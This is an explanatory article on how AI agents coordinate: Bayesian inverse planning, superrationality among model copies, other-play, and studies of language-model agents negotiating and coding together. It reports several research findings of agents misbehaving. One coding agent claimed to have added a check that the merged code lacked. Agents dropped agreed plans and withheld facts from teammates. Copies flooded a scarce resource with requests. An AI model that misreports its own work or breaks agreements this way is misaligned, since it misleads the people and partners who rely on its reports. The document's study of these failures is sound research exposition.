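P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For the last term, the observer asks how good each action would be for someone who had that goal. A common assumption is that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, so that

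P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q),

where Q is the expected future reward from the action, given the goal. At β = 0 the observer assumes that actions are random and learns nothing from them. As β grows, it treats the other agent as closer to a perfect planner, so each action tells it more.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be building the page or writing tests, and B can open either the page template or a test file. If B is building the page, opening the template is worth 2 more than opening the test file. If B is writing tests, opening the template is worth 1 less. With β = 1, B opens the template with probability 88% if it is building the page and 27% if it is writing tests. After seeing B open the template, A raises its probability that B is building the page from 50% to about 77%. A second action of the same kind raises it to about 91%.

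The inference is only as good as A's idea of what a sensible agent would do. If B habitually opens the template before writing tests, A will grow increasingly confident in the wrong answer.

### Two building blocks: best response and joint planning

An observer of several agents also has to work out who is acting with whom. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) build hypotheses about these groupings from two operations.

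*Best response* plans for one agent while holding the behaviour of the others fixed. In state s, the value of its action a is

Q(s, a) = the expected value of [Rᵢ + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, s′ the next state, a′ its next action, and γ the weight it gives to later rewards. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q.

*Joint planning* treats a team as one agent that controls every member's actions. Its formula has the same form, but the action is now a combination with one part for each member, and the reward is the sum of the members' rewards. Each member finds the best combination and does its part. Joint planning is a way to compute what team reasoning recommends, and it has the same weakness when several combinations tie for best. Shum and colleagues have each agent break ties at random, so the members can end up following different plans.

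A third operation, *replace*, takes the behaviour that either of these two has produced for some of the agents and makes it a fixed part of the environment for the rest. Level-k reasoning consists of best responses to best responses, and a single team is the case where all the agents plan jointly. The observer can also suppose that B and C plan jointly while A best-responds to their plan, which neither level-k reasoning nor a single team can represent.

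Shum and colleagues compared this model's judgments with those of 37 people who watched three hunters on a grid. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag took at least two hunters to catch and was worth 20 points, split among those who caught it. After each of three moves, the participants rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's estimates closely matched their ratings across nine scenes. A single move was often enough to reveal who was working together, and both the ratings and the estimates changed when a hunter who seemed to be after a stag turned towards a hare.

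The participants also predicted the hunters' next moves, and the model matched these predictions better than a level-k model without joint planning. However, the participants were judging other people's teamwork and did not have to coordinate with anyone themselves.

### Bayesian Delegation

In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied the same ideas to agents that had to cooperate. The agents share a kitchen laid out on a grid and have to deliver a dish within 100 time steps. They can see everything in the kitchen but not one another's intentions, and they can't exchange messages. The recipe consists of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate, some of which have to be done before others.

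In this method, *Bayesian Delegation*, each agent repeats four steps:

1. It lists every possible assignment of agents to the available subtasks, including those in which several agents share a subtask.
2. It gives each assignment a starting probability, which is higher if the agents can finish its subtasks sooner and zero if a subtask can't begin yet.
3. It watches what everyone does and updates the probabilities by inverse planning.
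4. It picks the most likely assignment and plans its own next move accordingly.

The agent sets new starting probabilities whenever a subtask ends or becomes available. It updates them using only what all the agents could see, not its own private intentions. Each agent therefore estimates which plan an outsider would think the group was following, which helps the agents reach the same answer.

Suppose two cooks, A and B, have a tomato and a lettuce to chop. A is closer to the tomato and B to the lettuce, so the division that suits them starts with a higher probability. Each then takes a step towards the nearer ingredient. Assume that such a step has probability 0.6 if the cook is working on that ingredient and 0.2 if it is working on the other. The update looks like this:

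| Assignment | Before | Probability of the two steps | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A tomato, B lettuce** | 40% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 72% |
| **A lettuce, B tomato** | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 4% |
| **Both tomato** | 20% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 12% |
| **Both lettuce** | 20% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 12% |

Both cooks now have good reason to follow the first assignment. Their actions then provide further evidence for it, so their beliefs converge without either cook sending a message.

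An agent's next action depends on how the subtasks are assigned. If agents A and B have separate subtasks, A predicts how B would carry out its subtask if everyone else stood still, and finds the best response to that prediction. This keeps the two out of each other's way. If they share a subtask, A works out the best joint plan as if a central planner controlled them both, and carries out its own part. For example, one agent may put a tomato on a counter so that the other can reach it from the far side.

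Bayesian Delegation thus combines best response with a shared plan. A gets its own part from the inferred assignment and, when the agents have separate subtasks, best-responds to B's expected movements while doing that part. The method lacks commitment, because A follows an assignment only while it remains the most likely one and is not obliged to warn B before switching.

### How well watching works

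Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four alternatives. One started with equal probabilities for all assignments but updated them as Bayesian Delegation does. Another started with the same probabilities as Bayesian Delegation but never updated them. "Divide and conquer" never let two agents share a subtask, and the "greedy" agent took whatever it could finish soonest and ignored the other agents. The results below are averages over three kitchens and three recipes, and all the agents in a team used the same method. A *shuffle* is an action that undoes the one before it, such as stepping left and then right.

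| Method | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Subtasks completed, two agents | Shuffles, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Delegation** | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 1.0 |
| **Equal starting probabilities** | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 5.3 |
| **No updating** | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 2.6 |
| **Divide and conquer** | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 13.1 |
| **Greedy** | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 17.2 |

For pairs, most of the advantage over equal probabilities comes from starting with a sensible guess about the partner's intentions. Agents that never learned from their partner took only about two more steps than Bayesian Delegation, a difference close to the margin of error. With three agents, the gap grew to about seven steps. Learning also mattered more in certain kitchens. Cooks can assemble a salad in three orders, and where a counter divided the kitchen, neither cook could do everything alone. If they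 started with different orders in mind and never updated, they could not recover. Sometimes each held an ingredient and waited for the other to put one down.

The divide-and-conquer and greedy methods almost always ran out of time in the divided kitchen, because passing an object across the counter requires two agents to work on the same subtask.

Wang and colleagues also paired agents that had never met and used different methods. A Bayesian Delegation agent with a greedy or divide-and-conquer partner took about 59 steps, compared with about 71 for two greedy or two divide-and-conquer agents. But agents with equal starting probabilities took only about one step more with the same partners, which suggests that much of the improvement came from at least one agent being able to plan a shared subtask. All these partners were programs pursuing the same recipe through the same list of subtasks,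 and none was faulty.

The method needs far more computation as teams grow. With five available subtasks, two agents have 25 possible assignments and ten agents have nearly ten million. An agent also can't tell when it has finished its own part of a shared subtask. After passing a tomato across the counter, it still treats the chopping as its job until the tomato is chopped, even though it could be fetching a plate.

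### Combining messages with observation

B can learn by watching that A has stopped editing the lookup function, but probably not that A stopped because the names are encrypted. A can give the reason in a message, which can be short if B already knows enough about the joint task to interpret it.

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates this kind of message. Two agents on a grid have to reach a target object, but only one knows which object it is. That agent can walk to the target, give up, or send its partner a single word for a colour or a shape. Reaching the target gives both agents 8 points, and every step takes away 1.

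Suppose the sender sends the word "red" when there is a red circle beside her and a red triangle beside the receiver. The word literally fits both, but if the target were the circle, the sender would have done better to fetch it herself, so the receiver should go to the triangle. Each agent reaches this conclusion by imagining how a single "we" would divide the work, and by using the word to narrow down which goal that "we" has.

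Stacy and colleagues tested the model on cases where it was best for the receiver to fetch the target. With nine objects on the grid, every word fitted at least two of them. Pairs using the model earned 71.5% of what a fully informed central controller would have earned. Pairs that worked out who was better placed to fetch each object, but otherwise took the word literally, earned 19.4%. Pairs whose receivers considered what else the sender could have said, but not who was better placed, earned 3.7%. Both partners in each pair reasoned the same way, so the simulation does not show what happens when they interpret a word differently.

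The developer's agents could send shorter messages in the same way. If B knows that A is writing the function B's page depends on, B can infer from "names encrypted" that it should stop work on the page. If B thinks A is only preparing test data, the same message gives it no reason to stop.

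## Copies of one model that cannot communicate

Someone who starts several agents at once often uses copies of the same model. Even if the developer's two agents cannot exchange messages, each can use its own reasoning as a guide to the other's, which gives it evidence that human colleagues lack about each other. If A thinks the problem through and chooses a dictionary, B has probably chosen one too.

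### The argument from identity

Suppose A and B have the same instructions and context, and are certain to make the same choice. In Hi-Lo, the only possible outcomes are then two dictionaries (worth 10) and two lists (worth 1), so A should return a dictionary. In this way of reasoning, called *superrationality*, each player knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, and predicts the other's choice from its own. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by Douglas Hofstadter.

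Accurate prediction alone would not be enough. A best-responding agent that found itself inclined towards a list would conclude that B was too, so its best response would be a list. A superrational agent instead compares the outcomes in which both copies act alike and chooses the best one.

The two kinds of reasoning can lead to opposite choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier example, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. A best-responding player treats its partner's probability of cooperating, p, as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 8p and defecting 6 + 4p, which is more for every p, so it defects. A superrational player lets its prediction depend on its own choice. If its partner makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 8r and defecting 10 − 4r, so it cooperates when r is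 above 5/6, or about 83%.

A's choice is evidence of what B did, even though it does not cause B's choice. The objection to cooperating is that B may have finished already, and A gets more by defecting whatever B did. But copies that ignore the evidence end up with 6 each instead of 8.

The developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. If she writes one instruction for both copies, her choice determines what both do, so she should write the rule that works best when both follow it.

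Superrationality also differs from team reasoning. Two copies working for rival shops could both cooperate because they reason alike, even if neither sees the other as a teammate. Agents from different makers could also reason as a team even if they had nothing else in common.

| | What A compares | What A needs to know about B |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | Its own actions, with B's behaviour held fixed | How likely B is to take each action |
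| **Superrationality** | Outcomes in which both act alike | That B reasons as A does |
| **Team reasoning** | All combinations of actions | That B sees itself as part of the same team |

Real copies are less alike than the argument assumes. They may have opened different files, and a language model usually samples its output at random, so two copies with identical contexts have the same probability of choosing each action but can still choose differently. This hardly matters in Hi-Lo, but it does in the climbing game, where two rewrites are worth 11, two patches are worth 7, and one of each is worth −30. Copies that rewrite 94% of the time and otherwise patch would average about 6.4, less than the 7 they would get by always patching.

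### Dividing work between copies

If the developer tells both copies only to "add search", and the copies are certain to act alike, both will write the lookup function or both will write the page, which is the worst result.

The copies can do better by choosing at random. If each writes the function with probability p, they split the work with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. With three copies and three tasks, only 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations cover all the tasks, a success rate of 22%. With five copies and five tasks, the rate is under 4%. Copies that can see what the others have picked could draw again until they differ, which takes a pair two attempts on average.

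An agreed label solves the problem at once. If both copies have the instruction "A writes the function and B writes the page", and each knows its own name, they follow the same rule and do different tasks. Both copies have to know about the label. A file that only A has opened might lead A to act differently from B, but neither copy would learn from it which task the other had taken.

### The best strategy that copies can share

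Copies that run the same model with the same instructions are following one strategy between them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, asked how good such a shared strategy can be. In one of their examples, two identical self-driving taxis serve a group that needs to go home and a group that needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same one. If each taxi goes to work with probability p, the expected payoff is

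1 + 2p(1 − p),

which peaks at 1.5 when both taxis toss a fair coin.

At that peak, neither taxi can do better by changing its strategy alone, because a taxi whose partner is tossing a coin gets 1.5 on average wherever it goes. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every common-payoff game with interchangeable players, a local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If no small change to the shared strategy would raise the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change.

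The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that one player could gain by switching to some action. Suppose every player instead switches to that action with a small probability ε. With two players, exactly one switches about 2ε of the time, and both switch ε² of the time. When ε is 1%, these are about 2% and 0.01%. As ε shrinks, the cases where both switch become negligible, and the cases where only one switches raise the payoff on average. A small shared change would therefore raise the payoff, which is impossible if the strategy is a local optimum.

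Once training the model that all the copies share reaches such an optimum, any further improvement would require changing at least two copies.

The theorem does not guarantee that the shared strategy is a good one. Taxis that toss coins earn 1.5, while taxis that always serve different groups earn 2. The converse of the theorem is false. If both groups are so large that each needs both taxis, tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is the worst strategy the taxis could share.

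The coin-tossing equilibrium can also break down when both taxis change their strategies slightly in different directions. If one becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does better by going to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, a shared optimum is stable under such small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. They then searched for the best shared strategy in games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best strategy they found involved randomness in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, but in none of the games that rewarded matching.

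Sometimes the copies do best by not dividing the work. In another example, ten robots earn a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Without labels, their best chance at the larger reward is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. This succeeds only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

The theorem also covers rules that someone writes before knowing which agent will have which role, such as "The taxi with the lower number goes home." Both taxis can use the same rule, and it earns the full 2 because it lets identical taxis act differently.

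### Conventions that depend on labels

A label works only if both copies read it the same way. If the software that starts the agents shuffles the task list for each one, "take the first task" may send both to the same task. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for strategies that don't rely on such labels.

In one coordination game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Without shared labels, the strangers cannot tell the nine apart, so if both pick from those, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both pick the tenth, they always match and score 0.9. People made the same kind of choice when they picked a single option worth 9 over three options worth 10.

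*Self-play*, in which a learning program trains by playing with itself, misses this solution. It settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 in training. A second program trained separately will probably settle on another lever, and the two will then score nothing together. Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, relabels the game at random for the partner during training. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

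the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, J is their expected score, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Only the choice of the tenth lever survives every relabelling.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give one another hints. The maximum score is 25. Exchanging the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so they used this as the relabelling. They trained twelve programs with each method, varying the network's design and random starting point:

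| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play with other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with practice at judging cards** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **All three** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play programs had developed private codes. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program.

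The first column of scores applies to copies of one model, because they come from the same training run and share the conventions learned in it, however arbitrary. The second column applies if the developer pairs different models, or an old version with a new one.

Other-play can still leave two equally good strategies that fail when paired with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-round game. In each round, two players each choose one of two levers, and they score 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making the second. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either convention gives an average total of 0.5. If one player repeats and the other switches, they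 never match in the second round after matching in the first, and the average falls to −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each program trains several strategies and keeps the one that a fixed scoring function ranks highest. The programs then match again, but only because they share the scoring function, which is itself an arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory for programs whose makers have agreed on nothing in advance, but accept that it could work where a central authority can recommend the rule to everyone, as a developer who controls both agents can.

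### Thirteen models playing against themselves

Sinishaw and colleagues tested whether language models can use the knowledge that they are playing a copy. Thirteen models played about 53,000 one-shot games without communication, and each was told that the other players were running the same model. Two were commercial models run on their makers' servers (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna), and the other eleven were smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

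In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoff table, with two to ten actions, and gave a probability for each action. From these probabilities Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the expected joint payoff a and converted it to a score s:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N,

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N.

O is the best possible joint payoff, W is the worst, and N is the payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. A score of 1 means the best outcome, 0 means that equilibrium, and −1 means the worst outcome.

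A score above 0 can be easy to get. In Hi-Lo, the worst symmetric equilibrium, which scores 0, has each agent play High with probability 1/11 and pays only 0.91. Two agents that each chose by coin toss would average 2.75, a score of 0.20. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had an average score between 0.15 and 0.20 at every number of actions, which is little evidence that it was predicting its partner.

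The two commercial models did far better. Gemini reached a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. GPT-5.6 scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about contributing to a shared good, and a game where both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. The players' interests partly conflict in these three games, and each copy was prompted to maximise its own reward. The lower scores may therefore come from following the prompt, and they don't show how copies would behave if told to maximise one principal's payoff.

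The smaller models often did well when the copies had to match and badly when they had to differ. Several scored below −0.5 in *anti-coordination* games, where players gain by choosing different actions. In a two-action version that pays 1 for different choices and 0 otherwise, a score of −0.5 means that each copy favors the same action, choosing it about 85% of the time, while tossing coins would score 0. Size did not explain the failures, since Gemma 3 12B scored below −0.5 and was among the larger ones.

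In that simple version, copies with nothing to tell them apart cannot score above 0, because they can choose different options at most half the time. The commercial models nevertheless did much better at anti-coordination than the smaller ones. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, although they write in their discussion that no player index was available to break the tie. If the prompts revealed these numbers, the commercial models may have done better by using them as labels, which is a different skill from coordinating without labels.

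Larger groups did worse. In a second set of games, two teams of two or three copies played each other. When players had two actions to choose from, every model beat the Nash benchmark in games that reward a team for getting enough members to choose the same action, with scores from 0.06 to 0.59. Eight of the eleven models scored below the benchmark in several other kinds of game. When players had three actions, most scores were between −0.07 and −0.26. Only Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B still clearly succeeded, scoring 0.24 and 0.21 in the games that had been easiest with two actions.

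Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to predict how several teammates will divide themselves among the actions. Three copies can split in four ways between two actions and in ten ways among three. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the expense, so the collapse has been shown only in small models. The teams in these games also had opponents, which the developer's agents do not have.

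### Matching without trying to

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares models with people on questions with no single best answer. It reuses 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham, such as choosing one of five US states and Canadian provinces. Respondents are told either to "pick" an option or to "coordinate", in which case they score only if a partner chooses the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

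The study measures agreement with a *coordination index*. If n people answer and m_j of them choose option j, the probability that two of them chosen at random gave the same answer is the sum of

m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

over all the options. Multiplying by the number of options makes 1 roughly the score for random answers. With five options, a score of 5 means that everyone agrees, and 2.5 means that two random answers match half the time. The averages for people and for two families of models were:

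| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to. The models agreed almost as often without trying as when they tried, which suggests that much of their success came from similar habits and little from reasoning about a partner. On a question about prizes, people's score rose from 1.46 to 4.33 when they had to coordinate, because nearly all of them then chose money, while the models' score fell from 2.80 to 2.71.

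These pairs were not strictly copies. The prompt described the partner only as "another LLM", and each family's results combine several versions of the model. In the study, agreement was higher within a family than across families. According to the study, people still did better than single families on the Nottingham questions, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, where Llama is ahead of people.

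Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often worked through elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. That would match a partner whose list had the same order, but the order was random. A model choosing among years sometimes picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, whereas most people picked 2000.

The models agreed more when they were told to choose as a person from the relevant city would. For Amsterdam, Qwen's score on the coordination questions rose from 1.92 to 2.80. A principal could do the same with any shared background, as long as every agent receives the same description.

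### When many agents make the same choice

The habits that help two copies match can cause trouble in a larger group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". The coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen agents picked the same name, was therefore at least 35%, although the agents could have chosen almost any name. Agents that share a branch name lose the separation that branches are meant to provide. Adding each agent's number to the name would have prevented the clashes.

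In a writing workshop, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Such duplication does little harm in story titles, but it can block every agent when they compete for a scarce resource. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

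A best-responding agent might reason that asking more often improves its own chances if the others don't change how often they ask. A superrational agent would expect its copies to make the same choice it does, so it would ask less often. The agents' similarity gave them this reason to ask less often, but they didn't act on it. Similarly, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

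Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all run the same model. But in one case, agents made similar choices even though they could message one another about their plans. Anthropic asked them to work together and each create something impressive, and more than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

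## Language-model agents that can talk and share work

Agents that can exchange messages do not always coordinate better, because a message helps only if it changes what they go on to do. *When Plans Collide*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses Bratman's account of shared intention to divide joint planning into three stages:

1. *Mutual responsiveness*: each agent finds out what it needs to know about its partner in order to plan.
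2. *Joint plan formation*: the agents negotiate one plan and commit to it, instead of making separate plans side by side.
3. *Subplan execution*: each agent's actions fit the plan, up to and including the final decision.

Pairs of language-model agents in the paper's experiments broke down at all three.

### A game with private projects

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) describe a game of the same kind in more detail. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has its own budget and its own projects, which its partner cannot see. A project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then decide at the same time what to buy. If they ask for more of any resource than the supply holds, both score nothing. Each game has four rounds.

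Each of these agents earns points only from its own projects, so they do not have a common payoff. Yao and colleagues measure the conflict with a *compatibility ratio*, which is the best total the pair can earn divided by the sum of what each could earn if it planned for itself alone. At a ratio of 1, both agents can reach their own best result, which is the closest this game comes to two agents serving one principal. At 0.5, they can earn only half the sum of their individual best results.

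The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, none of them a leading model today. Yao and colleagues used only games that every model had solved on its own, in one attempt, with all the information in front of it. They also had copies of each model play without exchanging messages:

| Compatibility ratio | Share of best joint reward, silent | Share of best joint reward, talking | Rounds over the supply, silent | Rounds over the supply, talking |
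|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| **0.8** | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| **1.0** | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Talking helped a great deal, even when the agents' interests did not conflict. The agents still had to agree on a combination of purchases, because several purchases could serve an agent equally well and not every combination fitted the supply. Even at a ratio of 1, copies that could talk failed to reach the best joint result in about 30% of rounds.

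Pairing two copies of the same model gave no advantage here. At a ratio of 1, Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 mini earned 97.9% of the best joint reward, compared with 91.1% for two copies of Sonnet and 94.0% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. At a ratio of 0.5, the mixed pair was ahead by more than ten points.

### Learning what a partner knows

According to *When Plans Collide*, agents disclosed too little about their projects to plan well together. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of this by putting both agents' projects in both sets of instructions, using pairs of Qwen and GPT-5 mini. The share of rounds in which the agents exceeded the supply fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and their earnings rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best joint reward. But they reached the best joint result no more often than before, in 50.0% of rounds compared with 52.9%. Missing information therefore explains some of the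 rounds that exceeded the supply, but not the pairs' failure to find the best plan.

Information matters more when the right choice depends on facts scattered across the group. Anthropic tested this with *hidden profiles*, tasks that psychologists devised for human groups. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points for the first candidate, and each also knows one point for the second that nobody else knows. Each agent therefore sees three points for the first candidate and only one for the second. The group as a whole has four points for the second, so the second is the better choice if all the points are equally important.

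Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, in which four agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these discussions helped little or even made the result worse.

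Anthropic describes the same pattern in human groups, where people never mention the facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the others seem to agree. If an agent's three teammates are about to choose the first candidate, its vote can't change the result, but sharing a fact that only it knows might. Neither best-response reasoning nor a joint intention gives the agent a reason to stay silent if it recognises that the fact is important and new to the others. Mythos 5's result suggests that stronger models are getting better at this, although even its groups fell well short of one fully informed agent.

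An agent may also have the information and fail to use it. In one failed run that Khatua and colleagues examined, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where it would put that function. A then wrote its own code as if B's would not exist.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a related problem in bargaining over a car. Agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about the other side, but their plans did not build on each other. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for $7,000 for her old car. The seller replied by adding accessories and cutting the trade-in price to $5,000. Each offer made sense alone, but the seller's removed the buyer's reason for paying more up front. Some of this may be hard bargaining, since buyers and sellers have opposed interests. But asking the agents to write down a plan for each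 trade did not clearly make their deals more efficient.

### Agreeing on a plan

Agents in Yao and colleagues' game sometimes agreed before they knew enough. An agent that proposed what the other should take usually did so in its first message, before either had described its projects. In the opening round, the partner followed about a fifth of these proposals exactly, and nearly half of the results fell short of the best possible. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

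The agents also used equal splits as a shortcut, asking for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. About half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. An equal split wastes resources if one agent's projects need mostly wood and the other's mostly stone, even though it looks fair. These wasteful splits became rare when each agent could see the other's projects.

The agents also tended to stick with mediocre plans. When they went over the supply, they almost never repeated their purchases in the next round. But when they stayed within it and did worse than they could have, they repeated their purchases 29% of the time, and 46% of the time when their interests were fully compatible. This was more common when they could see each other's projects, because they settled on a plan early and kept it. The best-responding agents in the climbing game similarly got stuck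 at 7, but they had no way to move together, whereas Yao's agents could have proposed a better plan in their next message.

Agents that write software together also have to agree on how their code will interact. Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of coding agents with and without a message channel. The pairs that could talk used up to a fifth of their actions on messages and had fewer merge conflicts, but they did not succeed significantly more often. Messages helped the agents decide who would edit which lines but did much less to help them settle how the two pieces of code would work together. One pair divided the lines correctly and still failed because neither agent had mentioned the values that its code would use. The developer's agents could similarly agree that A edits the lookup file and B the page template without ever saying "list" or "dictionary".

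When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 52% when it did not. Runs without conflicts also had a higher ratio of plans to questions, and successful runs mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. Agents may find it easier to plan when the task is easier, so this does not prove that early planning prevents conflicts, but the pattern held at nearly every level of difficulty.

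In all the pairs that divided their roles successfully, both agents also explicitly confirmed the division. This resembles the exchange STEAM's pilots used to begin a joint step. Other successful agents offered their partner two complete options, each stating what both agents would do, so the partner could settle the plan with one word.

Agreement gets harder as teams grow. On a small set of 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues saw the success rate fall from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

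### Carrying out the plan

In Yao and colleagues' game, agents often agreed on quantities in conversation and then bought different amounts. A language model labelled the transcripts, and by its labels, agents abandoned an agreement in 17% of all rounds and in 42% of rounds where purchases exceeded the supply. The labels matched human judgments only moderately well, so these percentages are approximate. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the split worked out its purchase from scratch, without mentioning the proposal in its private notes. In others, an agent noticed a purchase that would earn it more and dropped the plan it had proposed and its partner had accepted.

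The agents had private projects, but selfishness alone does not explain why they dropped the plan. Suppose the supply holds 10 units of wood, and A and B have agreed to take 6 and 4. If A takes 8 and B keeps to the agreement, they have asked for 12 and both score nothing. Even a selfish A would therefore stay within 6 units if it believed B's promise. If A takes more, it must have doubted B, miscounted, or lost track of the agreement. Yao and colleagues favour the last explanation, but acknowledge that they have not fully separated such lapses from deliberate defection. Giving the agents full information about each other's projects hardly changed how often they abandoned agreements (13.8% of rounds, against 14.8%).

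Agents also break promises when they have little to compete over. In a study by Khatua and colleagues, one coding agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner was working on a separate branch and could not see the agent's code.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the opposite problem, in which an agent ignores a partner's truthful report. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot verify, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent on a separate branch has to rely on such claims. Khatua and colleagues suggest giving the partner something it can check, such as the function's *signature*, the line of code that names the function and its inputs and often states what it returns. If A pasted the signature of its lookup function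 into a message, B could see whether the function was declared to return a dictionary.

### Which breakdowns are most common

Khatua and colleagues read 50 unsuccessful runs to find out why coordination failed, and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent knew what its partner was doing but acted as though it did not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, accounted for the other 26%. By this count, most failures happened after the agents had exchanged the information they needed.

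Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined a wider range of systems and an older generation of models. Their taxonomy, called MAST, sorts the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds and three categories. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages describe the state of the field in about 2024 and early 2025:

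| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | 44.2% | An agent disobeys its instructions, repeats a step, or does not know when to stop |
| **Between agents** | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, fails to ask, ignores a teammate, or acts against its own reasoning |
| **Checking the result** | 23.5% | The agents finish too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

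In one run, two such failures combined. A supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent had read that users log in with a phone number but did not tell the supervisor. When the login failed, the supervisor did not ask why, and the agents kept trying the same address.

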